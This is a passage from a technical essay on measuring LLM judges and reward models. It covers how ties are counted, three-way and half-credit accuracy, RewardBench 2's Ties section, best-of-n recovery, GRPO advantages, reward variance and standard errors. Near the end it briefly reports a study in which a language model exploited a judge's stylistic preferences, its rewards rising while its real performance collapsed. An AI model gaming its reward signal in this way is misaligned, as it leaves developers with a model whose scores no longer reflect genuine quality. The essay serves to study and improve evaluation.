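A single threshold also assumes that a given difference in score means the same thing everywhere on the scale. For Metric-X, calibration added ties mainly among high-scoring translations, which makes sense because most of the experts' ties were between error-free translations. One could first set a cut-off above which a translation counts as perfect, then calibrate on the remaining pairs. Using relative instead of absolute differences changed the results little.

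*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, the 2024 paper with the noise experiment described earlier, criticises WMT's use of this method because it favours metrics with continuous scores. The paper uses "sentinel metrics", scorers designed to expose flaws in the test. A coarse metric can gain the same advantage if noise is added to its scores. If the experts often tie, calibration can set a threshold just large enough to cancel the noise and restore the metric's original ties. If they seldom tie, it can set the threshold to zero and let the noise break the ties at random. Without the noise, the metric can only keep its ties, although its judgments are exactly as good.

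### If every pair has a better answer

In a test made only of damaged copies, the correct relation is never a tie, so T_b and T_e are both zero and three-way accuracy becomes W/N, which is strict accuracy. Calibration can't improve the score, because raising the threshold loses credit when it turns a correct order into a tie and gains none when it turns a wrong order into a tie. The best threshold is therefore zero, and three-way accuracy has all the weaknesses of strict accuracy, including its vulnerability to noise.

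Three-way accuracy becomes useful when the test also includes harmless edits. If u is the share of pairs that are equally good, then

three-way accuracy = (1 − u) × share of damage detected + u × share of harmless edits that leave the score unchanged.

The choice of u can decide which judge scores higher. Judge A in the earlier example detected 90% of the damage but changed its score on 40% of the paraphrases, while Judge B detected 80% and changed its score on 5%. With equal numbers of damaged copies and paraphrases, Judge A gets 75% and Judge B gets 87.5%. If only a tenth of the pairs are paraphrases, Judge A gets 87% and Judge B gets 81.5%. Their scores are equal when about 22% of the pairs are paraphrases. FBI, the benchmark of edited answers described earlier, is close to that point, with 516 harmless edits out of 2,400. Since the tester chooses the mix and it doesn't reflect how often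 equal answers occur in practice, it's better to publish the two rates separately as well.

### Matching how often people tie

A tester can also choose the threshold without looking at which pairs the scorer gets right. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, which tested a benchmark for AI-written research reports against experts' preferences, chose the threshold that brought the scorer's tie rate closest to the experts'. If several thresholds came equally close, it used the smallest.

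In the six-translation example, the experts tie on six pairs. Metric 2 ties on five with a threshold of 1 and on nine with a threshold of 2, so this method picks 1. That also happens to be one of the two best thresholds under calibration.

The two methods treat a useless scorer very differently. Calibration lets it tie on every pair, which scores 53.4% on the English-German data. Matching makes it tie as often as people do, but on the wrong pairs. If people tie at rate t and the scorer ties at the same rate at random, its expected three-way accuracy is

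t² + (1 − t)²/2.

With t = 53%, chance accuracy is about 39%. It is lowest at t = 1/3, where it is also 1/3, and is at most 50% for any tie rate up to two thirds.

In the published result, the benchmark's overall score agreed with the experts on 51.6% of pairs, which is better than chance if the experts judged a moderate share of pairs to be ties. Two experts agreed with each other on only 55.0% of pairs, so there was little room to do better.

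The low agreement between experts is partly due to the counting rule, which treated a pair as a disagreement if one expert declared a tie and the other didn't. The researchers report that giving these pairs half credit raises agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. This can't be quite right, since half credit on all of the remaining 45% of pairs would raise agreement to only 77.5%. Full credit would fit the figure. If full credit was used, one expert declared a tie and the other didn't on about 28% of pairs, and they picked opposite winners on only about 17%.

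### Three-way accuracy between two rubrics

The correct relation can come from an expert's rubric instead of people's verdicts. In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to write rubrics and tested these against rubrics written by experts. They collected eight responses to each of 700 questions on health, finance, law and research. A judge, Qwen3.5-27B, decided which criteria in each rubric every response met. The eight responses to a question form 28 pairs, and a pair counted as correct only if the model's rubric and the expert's rubric gave the same relation, whether higher, lower or equal.

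| Rubrics written by | Average length in tokens | τ_b | Three-way accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenRubric-8B | 1,253 | 0.364 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 647 | 0.352 | 58.0% |
| GenRubric-4B | 1,199 | 0.340 | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 303 | 0.259 | 42.7% |
| RubricARROW-8B | 109 | 0.195 | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 237 | 0.124 | 40.1% |

RubricARROW-8B, another model trained to write rubrics, beats the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base on τ_b but scores 13 points lower on three-way accuracy.

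Ties probably explain why RubricARROW got only 26.9% of pairs right. If the experts' totals seldom tie, random scores with many decimal places would get nearly 50% right. But RubricARROW's τ_b is positive, so it usually ordered more pairs correctly than wrongly. Most of the pairs it didn't get right must therefore be ones where only one of the two rubrics gave a tie. RubricARROW's rubrics have about six criteria at most, so their totals can take few values.

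Another result supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues also measured how often every response that scored highest under the model's rubric also scored highest under the expert's. Picking one of the eight responses at random would succeed at least 12.5% of the time, but RubricARROW succeeded on only 2.6% of the questions. It probably had several responses tied for first place on most questions, and a question counts as a failure if any one of them is wrong.

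Some of GenRubric's 34-point lead over RubricARROW in three-way accuracy may therefore come from longer rubrics that tie less often. GenRubric-8B is also well ahead on τ_b, so it probably orders responses better. However, Chen and colleagues leave questions where τ_b is undefined out of the average, as WMT did. A rubric that gives all eight responses the same total therefore loses credit under three-way accuracy but not under τ_b. The comparison between GenRubric-4B and GPT-5.2 is less clear, because each leads on one of the two measures.

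### Many right answers in RewardBench 2

All of these methods need either exact ties or a threshold. RewardBench 2 avoids both in its Ties section, which has 102 prompts with several right answers each. Malik and colleagues wrote the prompts by hand with help from AI models. According to the leaderboard page of the Allen Institute for AI, the score is a weighted combination of the two tests mentioned earlier. The order test requires that

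lowest right score > highest wrong score.

The gap test requires the gap between right and wrong answers to exceed the spread among the right ones:

lowest right score − highest wrong score > highest right score − lowest right score.

Here are four invented scorers on the rainbow prompt. Red, green and violet are right, and pink and brown are wrong.

| Scorer | Red | Green | Violet | Pink | Brown | Gap | Spread | Order test | Gap test |
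|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | pass | pass |
| Reward model 2 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.8 | pass | fail |
| LLM judge 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 | pass | pass |
| LLM judge 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | fail | fail |

Reward model 2 scores every right answer above the wrong ones, but the gap between its scores for red and violet is far larger than the gap between violet and pink. Training a language model with these scores would strongly reward answering "red" every time and only weakly discourage answering "pink". The gap test detects this problem. LLM judge 2 gets no credit for giving every answer the same score, so tying helps only among the right answers.

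Neither test requires two scores to be exactly equal, and neither needs a threshold set for each scorer.

The order test is hard to pass by luck. With three right answers and two wrong ones, random scores would pass one time in ten. With seven of each, they would pass one time in 3,432, compared with one in four in the benchmark's other sections. The gap test also gets harder as the number of right answers grows, because the spread between their highest and lowest scores tends to widen. If the scores of right answers are drawn at random from the same bell curve, the expected spread among seven is about 2.4 times the expected spread between two.

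### Scores on the Ties section

The table shows the 2025 paper's results for five scorers and their averages across the other five sections, calculated from the published figures.

| Scorer | Ties | Average of the other five | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 90.6 | 78.5 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.1 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83.7 | 75.0 | 76.5 |
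| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2 | 77.0 | 75.4 |

The best model overall scores more than nine points below LMUnit-llama3.1-70b on Ties. A model that is good at finding the one right answer may not give similar scores to several right answers.

The reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves give some idea of what helps. When they used a larger version of the same starting model and the same training data, the Ties score rose from 60.6 to 83.1 in one family of models and from 76.4 to 88.3 in another. The data mattered too. Reward models built on Qwen 7B Instruct scored 62.4 with one set of preference data and 56.0 with another, but 87.6 with both. The same combination raised the score much less for other starting models, so the gain isn't a general rule. (These are the best models from several training runs, chosen by their overall scores, so the Ties scores also reflect differences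 in training settings.)

*Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports that giving the judge Qwen3-32B a set of rubrics raised its Ties score from 56.86% to 82.35%, a far larger gain than in any other section. These percentages correspond to 58 and 84 of 102 prompts, so they are probably simple pass rates. If so, they aren't comparable with the weighted scores in the table.

The paper also averages its overall result differently from RewardBench 2. It counts every prompt equally, which gives the Ties section a weight of 5.5%, and the result rises from 75.55% to 82.27%. RewardBench 2 officially gives each section the same weight, and the result would then rise from 70.9% to 79.4%.

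Some researchers leave the section out. *Beyond Rubrics* excludes it because the judges in that study must pick a single best response from four. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) excludes it because the section is scored differently from the rest of the benchmark. In the remaining sections, that study counts a judge as correct only if the right answer alone has the highest average score, so a tie for first place is an error.

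These are reasonable choices for such experiments, but they change what a RewardBench 2 score means. Claude Opus 4 leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 1.1 points when all six sections are counted, but trails it by two points when the Ties section is left out.

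## What do ties cost when scores are used to select or train?

A scorer loses at most one point for a tie on a test pair. When people use the scores to pick an answer or to train a language model, the effect of a tie depends on which answers tie and how the software handles the tie.

### A tie for first place

In best-of-n selection, the system returns the answer with the highest score. If several answers tie for that score, the system needs another way to choose between them. It may pick one at random or take the first in the list, which is equivalent if the list is in random order.

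Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives an example with four answers whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge returns the first. If all four tie, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. Landesberg measures such losses with recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that a judge achieves:

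recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best answer − random pick),

where each term is an average quality. Here are four invented judges scoring these answers, listed from best to worst.

| Judge | Scores | Strict accuracy | Half-credit accuracy | Expected quality | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 7, 7, 7 | 50% | 75% | 0.90 | 100% |
| B | 9, 9, 8, 7 | 83% | 92% | 0.80 | 37% |
| C | 8, 9, 7, 6 | 83% | 83% | 0.70 | −27% |
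| D | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0% | 50% | 0.74 | 0% |

Judge A ties on half of the six pairs, but none of those ties involves the best answer, so A loses none of the possible gain. Judge B ties on only one pair but loses almost two thirds of the gain. B and C have the same strict accuracy, although B returns the best answer half the time and C never does. With half credit for ties, B scores higher than C, but both score higher than A, because a tie between the two worst answers counts as much as a tie for first place. With more than two answers, a tester should therefore also measure how often the judge picks the best one, splitting the credit between answers that tie for first. On this measure, A scores 100%, B 50%, C 0% and D 25%.

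With only two answers, half credit is the right rule. Suppose the better answer is better by g in every pair. Compared with always taking the worse answer, a random choice gains g/2 on average. The judge gains g when it is right, g/2 when it ties and nothing when it is wrong, so

recovery = 2 × half-credit accuracy − 1.

If the gaps differ between pairs, each pair has to count in proportion to its gap.

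### GPT-5 choosing among four answers

Landesberg's main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. Llama-3.3-70B generated three answers to each prompt, two under the same instructions and one under different ones, and a larger Llama model generated a fourth. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. The data included a reference label between 0 and 1 for each answer.

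GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores, and 66.5% of pairs tied. It agreed with the reference labels on 67.6% of the pairs it didn't tie, and its accuracy was 55.2% with half credit for ties. It recovered 21.0% of the possible gain (95% confidence interval 18.9 to 23.3%) and picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random choice.

The 67.6% is misleading here because it leaves out ties, and a system that must return an answer can't skip them. Strict accuracy would be a little over 20%, which makes GPT-5 look far worse than guessing. Half-credit accuracy correctly shows that it is slightly better than guessing.

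At least two answers shared the top score on 99% of prompts. GPT-5 must have given similar answers the same few scores. Landesberg attributes the ties to the small number of distinct scores, but that can't be the main reason, because a judge that used 20 scores independently and equally often would give tied scores to 5% of pairs and a tied top score on about 10% of prompts. Landesberg's simulation supports this, since reducing a continuous score to 20 steps lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while reducing it to five steps lowered recovery to 40.8%.

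Some of GPT-5's ties were correct, but at most a quarter can be, because the reference labels tie on 16.1% of pairs. That is close to one in six, the share we would expect if the two answers written under the same instructions nearly always had equal labels.

The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the labels was 0.47 across all answers but 0.27 within prompts, so a tester who checked only the overall correlation would have missed the problem. The overall figure was higher because most of the variation in both scores and labels was between prompts. GPT-5's scores largely matched the labels on which prompts had good answers, but this doesn't help to choose among answers to one prompt. Rescaling the scores to fit the labels raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across five judges but left recovery almost unchanged.

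When Landesberg also used each answer's length in the fit, recovery rose by 2.6 points but decided-pair accuracy fell by 3.7, so a tester who relied on decided-pair accuracy would have rejected an improvement. The new choices must have been somewhat better than a coin toss, because recovery already assumes random tie-breaking. Landesberg says instead that breaking ties raises recovery mechanically. Decided-pair accuracy probably fell because it now included close pairs that the judge had previously tied.

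Easy comparisons can hide these problems. Each prompt also had a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer. Including it raised recovery to 67.2% and decided-pair accuracy to 88.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the other four. Comparisons with badly damaged copies can inflate a judge's scores in the same way.

Landesberg takes the reference labels as given, so any errors in them would affect the measured recovery. Recovery also depends heavily on the judge. On 500 of the prompts, it was 69.4% with GPT-5.2, 47.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 18.6% with Llama-3.3-70B.

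### Does comparing the answers directly help?

Landesberg then had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs twice, first by scoring each answer separately and then by comparing the two in one prompt. The strict figures in the table follow from the tie rates and the accuracies on decided pairs.

| Method | Tie rate | Decided pairs | Strict | Half-credit | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 59.8% | 75.2% | about 30% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
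| Pairwise | 3.9% | 81.1% | about 78% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

Strict accuracy rises by about 48 points, but breaking the same number of ties at random would have added 28. The other 20 points, which half-credit accuracy also shows, are a real improvement. GPT-5's separate scores tied on 3,662 pairs where the labels favoured one answer. When GPT-5 compared the answers directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time.

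The two recovery figures match the formula for equal gaps almost exactly, so Landesberg may have calculated them from accuracy rather than from the quality of the chosen answers. GPT-5 was right on 66.3% of the pairs with small gaps and 94.1% of those with large ones, so weighting by the gaps would probably give a higher recovery for pairwise judging. But 500 of the pairs included an unhelpful answer, which made the test easier.

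The benefit of pairwise judging is much less certain with four answers. In one test on 3,741 prompts, combining the available pairwise verdicts recovered 51.3% of the possible gain, compared with 20.7% for separate scores. But only 0.02% of those prompts had verdicts for all six pairs. When Landesberg ran all six comparisons on a smaller set of prompts, pairwise judging did worse. The table shows the share of the possible gain recovered.

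| Judge | Prompts | Separate scores | All six comparisons | Four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The six comparisons also used at least twice as many tokens as the separate scores. These samples are small, and it's odd that four comparisons did better than six with both judges. GPT-5's separate scores recovered 79.8% here and 21.0% in the main experiment, so the two tests must differ in some other way, perhaps in their labels. I'd conclude only that success on pairs doesn't guarantee success on larger groups, not that pairwise judging is worse for best-of-4.

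Averaging repeated scores is another way to break ties. On 500 prompts, scoring every answer five times cut the share with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Most of the broken ties must have been resolved almost at random. Rescoring only the two leading answers, and only when the lead was small, reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 judge calls per prompt instead of 20.

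Some selection methods allow ties. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), the judge may state no preference, because forcing a choice between two equally right or equally wrong answers would add noise. If the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, the method picks a winner at random. On average, this has the same effect as giving each answer half credit.

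### When a whole group gets the same reward

Ties can do more harm in training than in selection. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the language model writes several answers to a prompt and the scorer gives each one a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

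If four answers get rewards of 7, 7, 7 and 8, the average is 7.25 and the advantages are −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and +0.75. If all four get a 7, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that prompt.

Suppose each answer has an independent 80% chance of passing a pass-or-fail judge. All eight answers in a group will then get the same verdict 17% of the time. If the language model improves until 95% of its answers pass, this rises to 66%, so more of the computing time goes to prompts from which the model learns nothing.

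Ties also matter when only some of the answers share a reward. Write rᵢ for the reward of answer i, r̄ for the group's average, and gᵢ for the change to the model that would make answer i more likely. For n answers, the total update is

sum over answers of (rᵢ − r̄)gᵢ = (1/n) × sum over pairs of (rᵢ − rⱼ)(gᵢ − gⱼ).

Each pair of answers moves the model towards the one with the higher reward, in proportion to the difference between the two rewards. This helps when the pair is ranked correctly and does harm when it is ranked wrongly, while a tied pair has no effect. Half credit also puts a tie midway between right and wrong, so it suits this kind of training better than strict accuracy does, although it ignores the size of the difference. A tie can still do harm because both answers are also compared with the rest of the group. If a good answer and a flawed copy of it both get an 8 when the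 group average is 7, training makes the flaw more likely as well as the good answer.

GRPO usually also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rewards of 7, 7, 7 and 7.001 then have practically the same effect as 7, 7, 7 and 8. If the 0.001 difference is an accident, it changes the model as much as a real difference would, but in a random direction, so a tie would have been better. Adding tiny random numbers to the scores therefore adds noise to training, though it does no harm in best-of-n selection, where the system has to choose anyway.

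Developers can also use ranks as rewards. In one experiment in *EnGRICH* (2026), a judge compares the answers in a tournament, and an answer drops out after two losses. With K answers, the one ranked ρ gets a reward of

1 − (ρ − 1)/(K − 1).

If every answer has its own rank, the rewards always run from 1 to 0 in equal steps. This gives every group a training signal, but it creates large reward differences between answers that may be equally good.

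Decided-pair accuracy is useful when a scorer labels pairs for later training and the developer discards the ties, because it gives the share of the remaining labels that are correct. Coverage gives the share of pairs that remain. Based on GPT-5's results above, separate scores would label about 2,800 of the 7,000 pairs and get about 700 of those wrong. Direct comparison would label about 6,700 and get about 1,300 wrong.

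### How an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model can order every pair correctly, without a single tie, and still be a poor teacher if its scores are too close together. Razin and colleagues measure how far apart the scores are with the reward variance,

Var(r) = average of (r(y) − r̄)² = ½ × average of (r(y) − r(y′))²,

where y and y′ are independent answers from the language model in training and r̄ is the average reward of its answers. Under their sign-based definition of accuracy, a tie is an error if one answer is truly better, as in strict accuracy, and the only correct result if the answers are truly equal.

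The variance of a model's scores doesn't determine how often it ties. A judge that gives half of all answers a 1 and the rest a 0 ties on half of all pairs, but its variance of 0.25 is the highest possible on a scale from 0 to 1. A reward model whose scores all lie between 0.500 and 0.503 may never tie, yet its variance is below 0.000003.

Razin and colleagues proved that low variance slows training. A language model turns its internal scores for possible next tokens into probabilities with a function called softmax. When the reward variance is low, this makes the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step, very small. The gradient could in principle grow quickly once training starts. They showed that it can't, because the quantities that control its growth are small too. The minimum time to raise the average reward by a given amount is proportional to

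(reward variance)^(−1/3),

so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer.

The same idea explains how training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong. The accurate model ranks all the answers correctly, but its scores have almost no variance. The inaccurate one scores one very good answer far above the rest, so training quickly makes that answer more likely, even though the other answers are ranked in the wrong order.

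Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and treated the scores of the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They made another by shrinking the differences between the true rewards. All the scores were on a common scale. The table shows some of the reward models.

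| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True rewards, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True rewards | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward model raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones did. Early in training, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the true reward. After one pass through the prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94.

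The negative correlations shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because there were only a few reward models and one of them was perfectly accurate and slow by design. Speed is also only part of what matters. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could fall as the language model exploited their mistakes. Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 increases their variance but also amplifies the noise in training, and it didn't change the pattern in preliminary tests.

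Reward variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model, because it is measured only over the language model's own answers. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, on several language models. The best reward model differed from one language model to another. The one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance with every language model. Its own reward also rose the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

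### Mistakes that do little harm

Strict accuracy penalizes every wrong order and every tie equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that these errors differ in how they affect training. Training usually doesn't make an answer more likely if its reward is below the average for the language model's answers, so its exact score hardly matters. The exact score also hardly matters for an answer that the model almost never writes.

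Mediocre answers can be a bigger problem. If the model writes a mediocre answer more often than the best one, and the mediocre answer's reward is above average, training can concentrate on it and stall for a very long time. Mistakenly giving the mediocre answer a low reward can therefore speed up learning.

A mathematics grader that gives 1 for a fully correct solution and 0 for anything else ties a partly correct solution with nonsense. Strict accuracy counts this as an error, but the tie may help training. Shang and colleagues found that rewarding partly correct answers can slow training if the model is much more likely to write those than fully correct ones.

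They also designed versions of accuracy that account for how much harm each wrongly ordered pair does. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak. Their proofs cover a simplified language model answering a single prompt.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict later performance?

In an early direct test, Frick, Li and colleagues (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, 2024) used nine reward models to choose training pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, producing nine new language models. They then collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena users on these and some existing models. The new models' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216. Four were slightly below the original model's 1178, though within the margin of error.

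The best predictor of the final ratings was how often a reward model agreed with people's votes on other answers, leaving out votes for a tie. The correlation was 0.77, but with only nine reward models, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-16 results well (a correlation of 0.87), but it is much less useful for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but suitable reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 worked about equally well. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model had different starting points, even when the benchmark score was high. For example, reward models based on Llama 3.1 Instruct often barely improved a Tulu 3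 language model, although both descend from the same Llama base model. A tester can use the benchmark to rule out weak reward models, but not to pick the best of the good ones for training.

These studies can't show which rule for counting ties predicts best, because they mostly used reward models with finely graded scores. Such scores seldom tie, so all the rules would give nearly the same accuracy. The support for half credit in selection comes from arithmetic, since a random pick between two tied responses is right half the time on average, and from tests like Landesberg's of judges that tie often.

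*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results. Both are higher than those of the two older benchmarks it was compared with, but the published values seem to come from ranking only six reward models, which is too few to rule out chance.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (*R-Align*, 2026) compared two LLM judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. They used each judge to train the same language model. The model kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B, but its performance collapsed when trained with RRM-32B, even as its rewards rose. Both judges have to pick a winner, so ties can't explain the difference.

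The judges did differ in their reasoning. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro check whether each correct verdict rested on the right reasons, such as a factual error rather than the layout. The reasons were wrong in 20 to 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts, depending on the benchmark, and in 37 to 62% of RRM-32B's. A language model trained on a judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's preference for bullet points, even if that preference gave the right answers on the benchmark. With only two judges, this explanation is plausible but not established.

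Which judge looks better can also depend on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared language models that learned from a judge trained for the task with models that learned from the same judge without that training. When the judges wrote out their reasoning, the model that learned from the trained judge reached a peak rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the other model was at 542. When the judges gave only their verdicts, the model that learned from the trained judge stayed ahead throughout, with a peak of 961 against 476.

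## How certain is the result, and what should be reported?

A test set is a sample of the pairs a tester could have made. In the earlier ten-item rubric example, 1,000 pairs would give about 716 wins, 247 ties and 37 losses. Another 1,000 pairs made in the same way would give slightly different counts. The standard error estimates how much a result typically varies from one sample to the next.

### Standard errors for three counting rules

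*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as random draws from a much larger pool. If the pairs are independent, the standard error is the standard deviation of the credit per pair divided by the square root of the number of pairs. The symbols s, h and a stand for strict, half-credit and decided-pair accuracy.

| Measure | Standard error | Result | Error in points | 95% interval |
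|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | √(s(1 − s)/N) | 71.6% | 1.4 | 68.8–74.4% |
| Half-credit | √(((W + T/4)/N − h²)/N) | 83.95% | 0.9 | 82.3–85.6% |
| Decided pairs | √(a(1 − a)/(W + L)) | 95.1% | 0.8 | 93.5–96.6% |

The interval is the result plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For half-credit accuracy, the first formula would give 1.2 points instead of 0.9, because that formula is valid only when every pair earns either 0 or 1. Miller found this mistake in the report on Meta's Llama 3 models, where some scores were fractions.

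Decided-pair accuracy has the smallest standard error here because its result is close to 100%, and the result is that high because the measure leaves out 247 ties. The small error doesn't make it the best measure. For example, a judge that gives every answer a 7 has a standard error of zero under half credit, even though it can't tell better answers from worse ones.

The formulas also fail when a scorer gets everything right. If it decides 20 pairs and orders all of them correctly, the estimated error is zero, yet a scorer with a true accuracy of 86% would get the same result about 5% of the time. A Wilson interval, which still works near 0% and 100%, is 84% to 100% here.

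### Several damaged copies of one original

Suppose the 1,000 pairs come from 250 originals with four damaged copies each. The four results for one original are not independent, because they share the original's score and a topic that the judge may handle well or badly. If the judge scores the original too low, the original may tie with or lose to all four copies.

If each original has m copies and the results for two copies of the same original have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

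√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With four copies and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1.38. The standard error of strict accuracy rises from 1.4 to 2.0 points, so the 1,000 pairs give about as much precision as 530 independent ones. A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. Miller reports that allowing for related questions raised the standard error by a factor of 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. That implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the factor was 3.05.

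A cluster bootstrap corrects the error without anyone having to estimate ρ:

1. Draw 250 originals at random from the 250, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Include all the copies of each original drawn, as many times as it was drawn.
3. Recompute the accuracy.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

Miller considers a formula sufficient in most cases:

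clustered error = (1/N) × √(sum over originals of (sum over copies of (credit − average credit))²).

The formula adds up the copies of each original before squaring, so four failures on one original contribute four times as much as four failures on different originals would if each were the only copy of its original. The bootstrap is more convenient for decided-pair accuracy because it also recomputes the number of decided pairs in each resample.

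The originals may themselves be related. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how judges react to reworded prompts, draws 130 preference items from 68 MT-Bench questions, so its researchers also resampled whole questions. In doing so, they found that an earlier script had resampled single items for two of their four tasks but labelled the result as resampling by source. A tester should resample at the highest level at which pairs share material. Even then, an interval based on few groups is unreliable. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests defences against AI-written scams, resamples 20 families of scenarios, and its researchers warn that the intervals describe only scenarios built in this way.

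### Comparing two scorers on the same pairs

When two scorers judge the same pairs, the tester should compare them using the difference in credit on each pair. Here are invented results for the judge above (A) and a second judge (B).

| | B right | B ties | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 610 | 60 | 46 | 716 |
| A ties | 135 | 55 | 57 | 247 |
| A wrong | 15 | 5 | 17 | 37 |
| Total | 760 | 120 | 120 | 1,000 |

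Under strict counting, the comparison depends only on pairs that exactly one judge gets right. B alone is right on 150 pairs and A alone on 106, so B leads by 4.4 points. If ties earn half credit, B gets half a credit more than A on a pair where A ties and B is right, and A gets a full credit more on a pair where A is right and B is wrong. A then leads by 1.95 points.

If δ is the difference in credit on a pair, the standard error of the average difference is

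√((average of δ² − (average of δ)²)/N).

This gives a standard error of 1.6 points for the strict comparison and 1.1 for half credit. B's strict lead is therefore fairly secure (95% interval 1.3 to 7.5 points), while A's half-credit lead could be chance (−0.2 to 4.1). Treating the two results as coming from separate test sets would give larger standard errors of 2.0 and 1.4 points. When the pairs include several copies of each original, the tester can run the cluster bootstrap on δ, using the same draws for both judges.

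Decided-pair accuracy is 95.1% for A and 86.4% for B, but the two figures cover different pairs. On the 688 pairs that both judges decided, A was right 95.3% of the time and B 90.8%. About half of A's lead came from tying on pairs that were also hard for B. When A tied and B didn't, B was right only 70% of the time.

A reader who has only two published accuracies can still estimate the standard error of their difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of one model's accuracy. For scorers near 90% on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, that is roughly half a point, so a lead of less than about one point is weak evidence that one scorer is better. Wang's data came from tests of language models, not reward models, so the rule is only a rough guide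 here.

### What repeated runs can fix

Running a judge three times on 1,000 pairs doesn't produce 3,000 independent results. The tester should first average the credit for each pair over the runs, then compute the standard error from the 1,000 averages. More runs reduce the noise from the judge's randomness, but not the uncertainty from having only 1,000 pairs. In an example by Miller where difficulty is evenly spread, a second run cuts the variance by a third, and unlimited runs would cut it by only two thirds.

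Wang found that randomness in the answers usually contributes more to a paired difference than the choice of questions does. On the coding test HumanEval, which has 164 questions, two typical models must differ by 11 points for a significant result if the analysis ignores pairing. Pairing lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Miller advises against reducing noise by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely token, unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. In the earlier example of a ten-point judge whose most likely score was 8 for both responses, a temperature of zero would turn a real preference into a permanent tie. Some noise would also remain. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports standard deviations of up to 4 points between runs at temperature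 zero.

### Average over pairs or over kinds of damage?

Averaging accuracy over all pairs weights each kind of damage by its number of pairs, while averaging the per-kind accuracies weights every kind equally, even those with few pairs.

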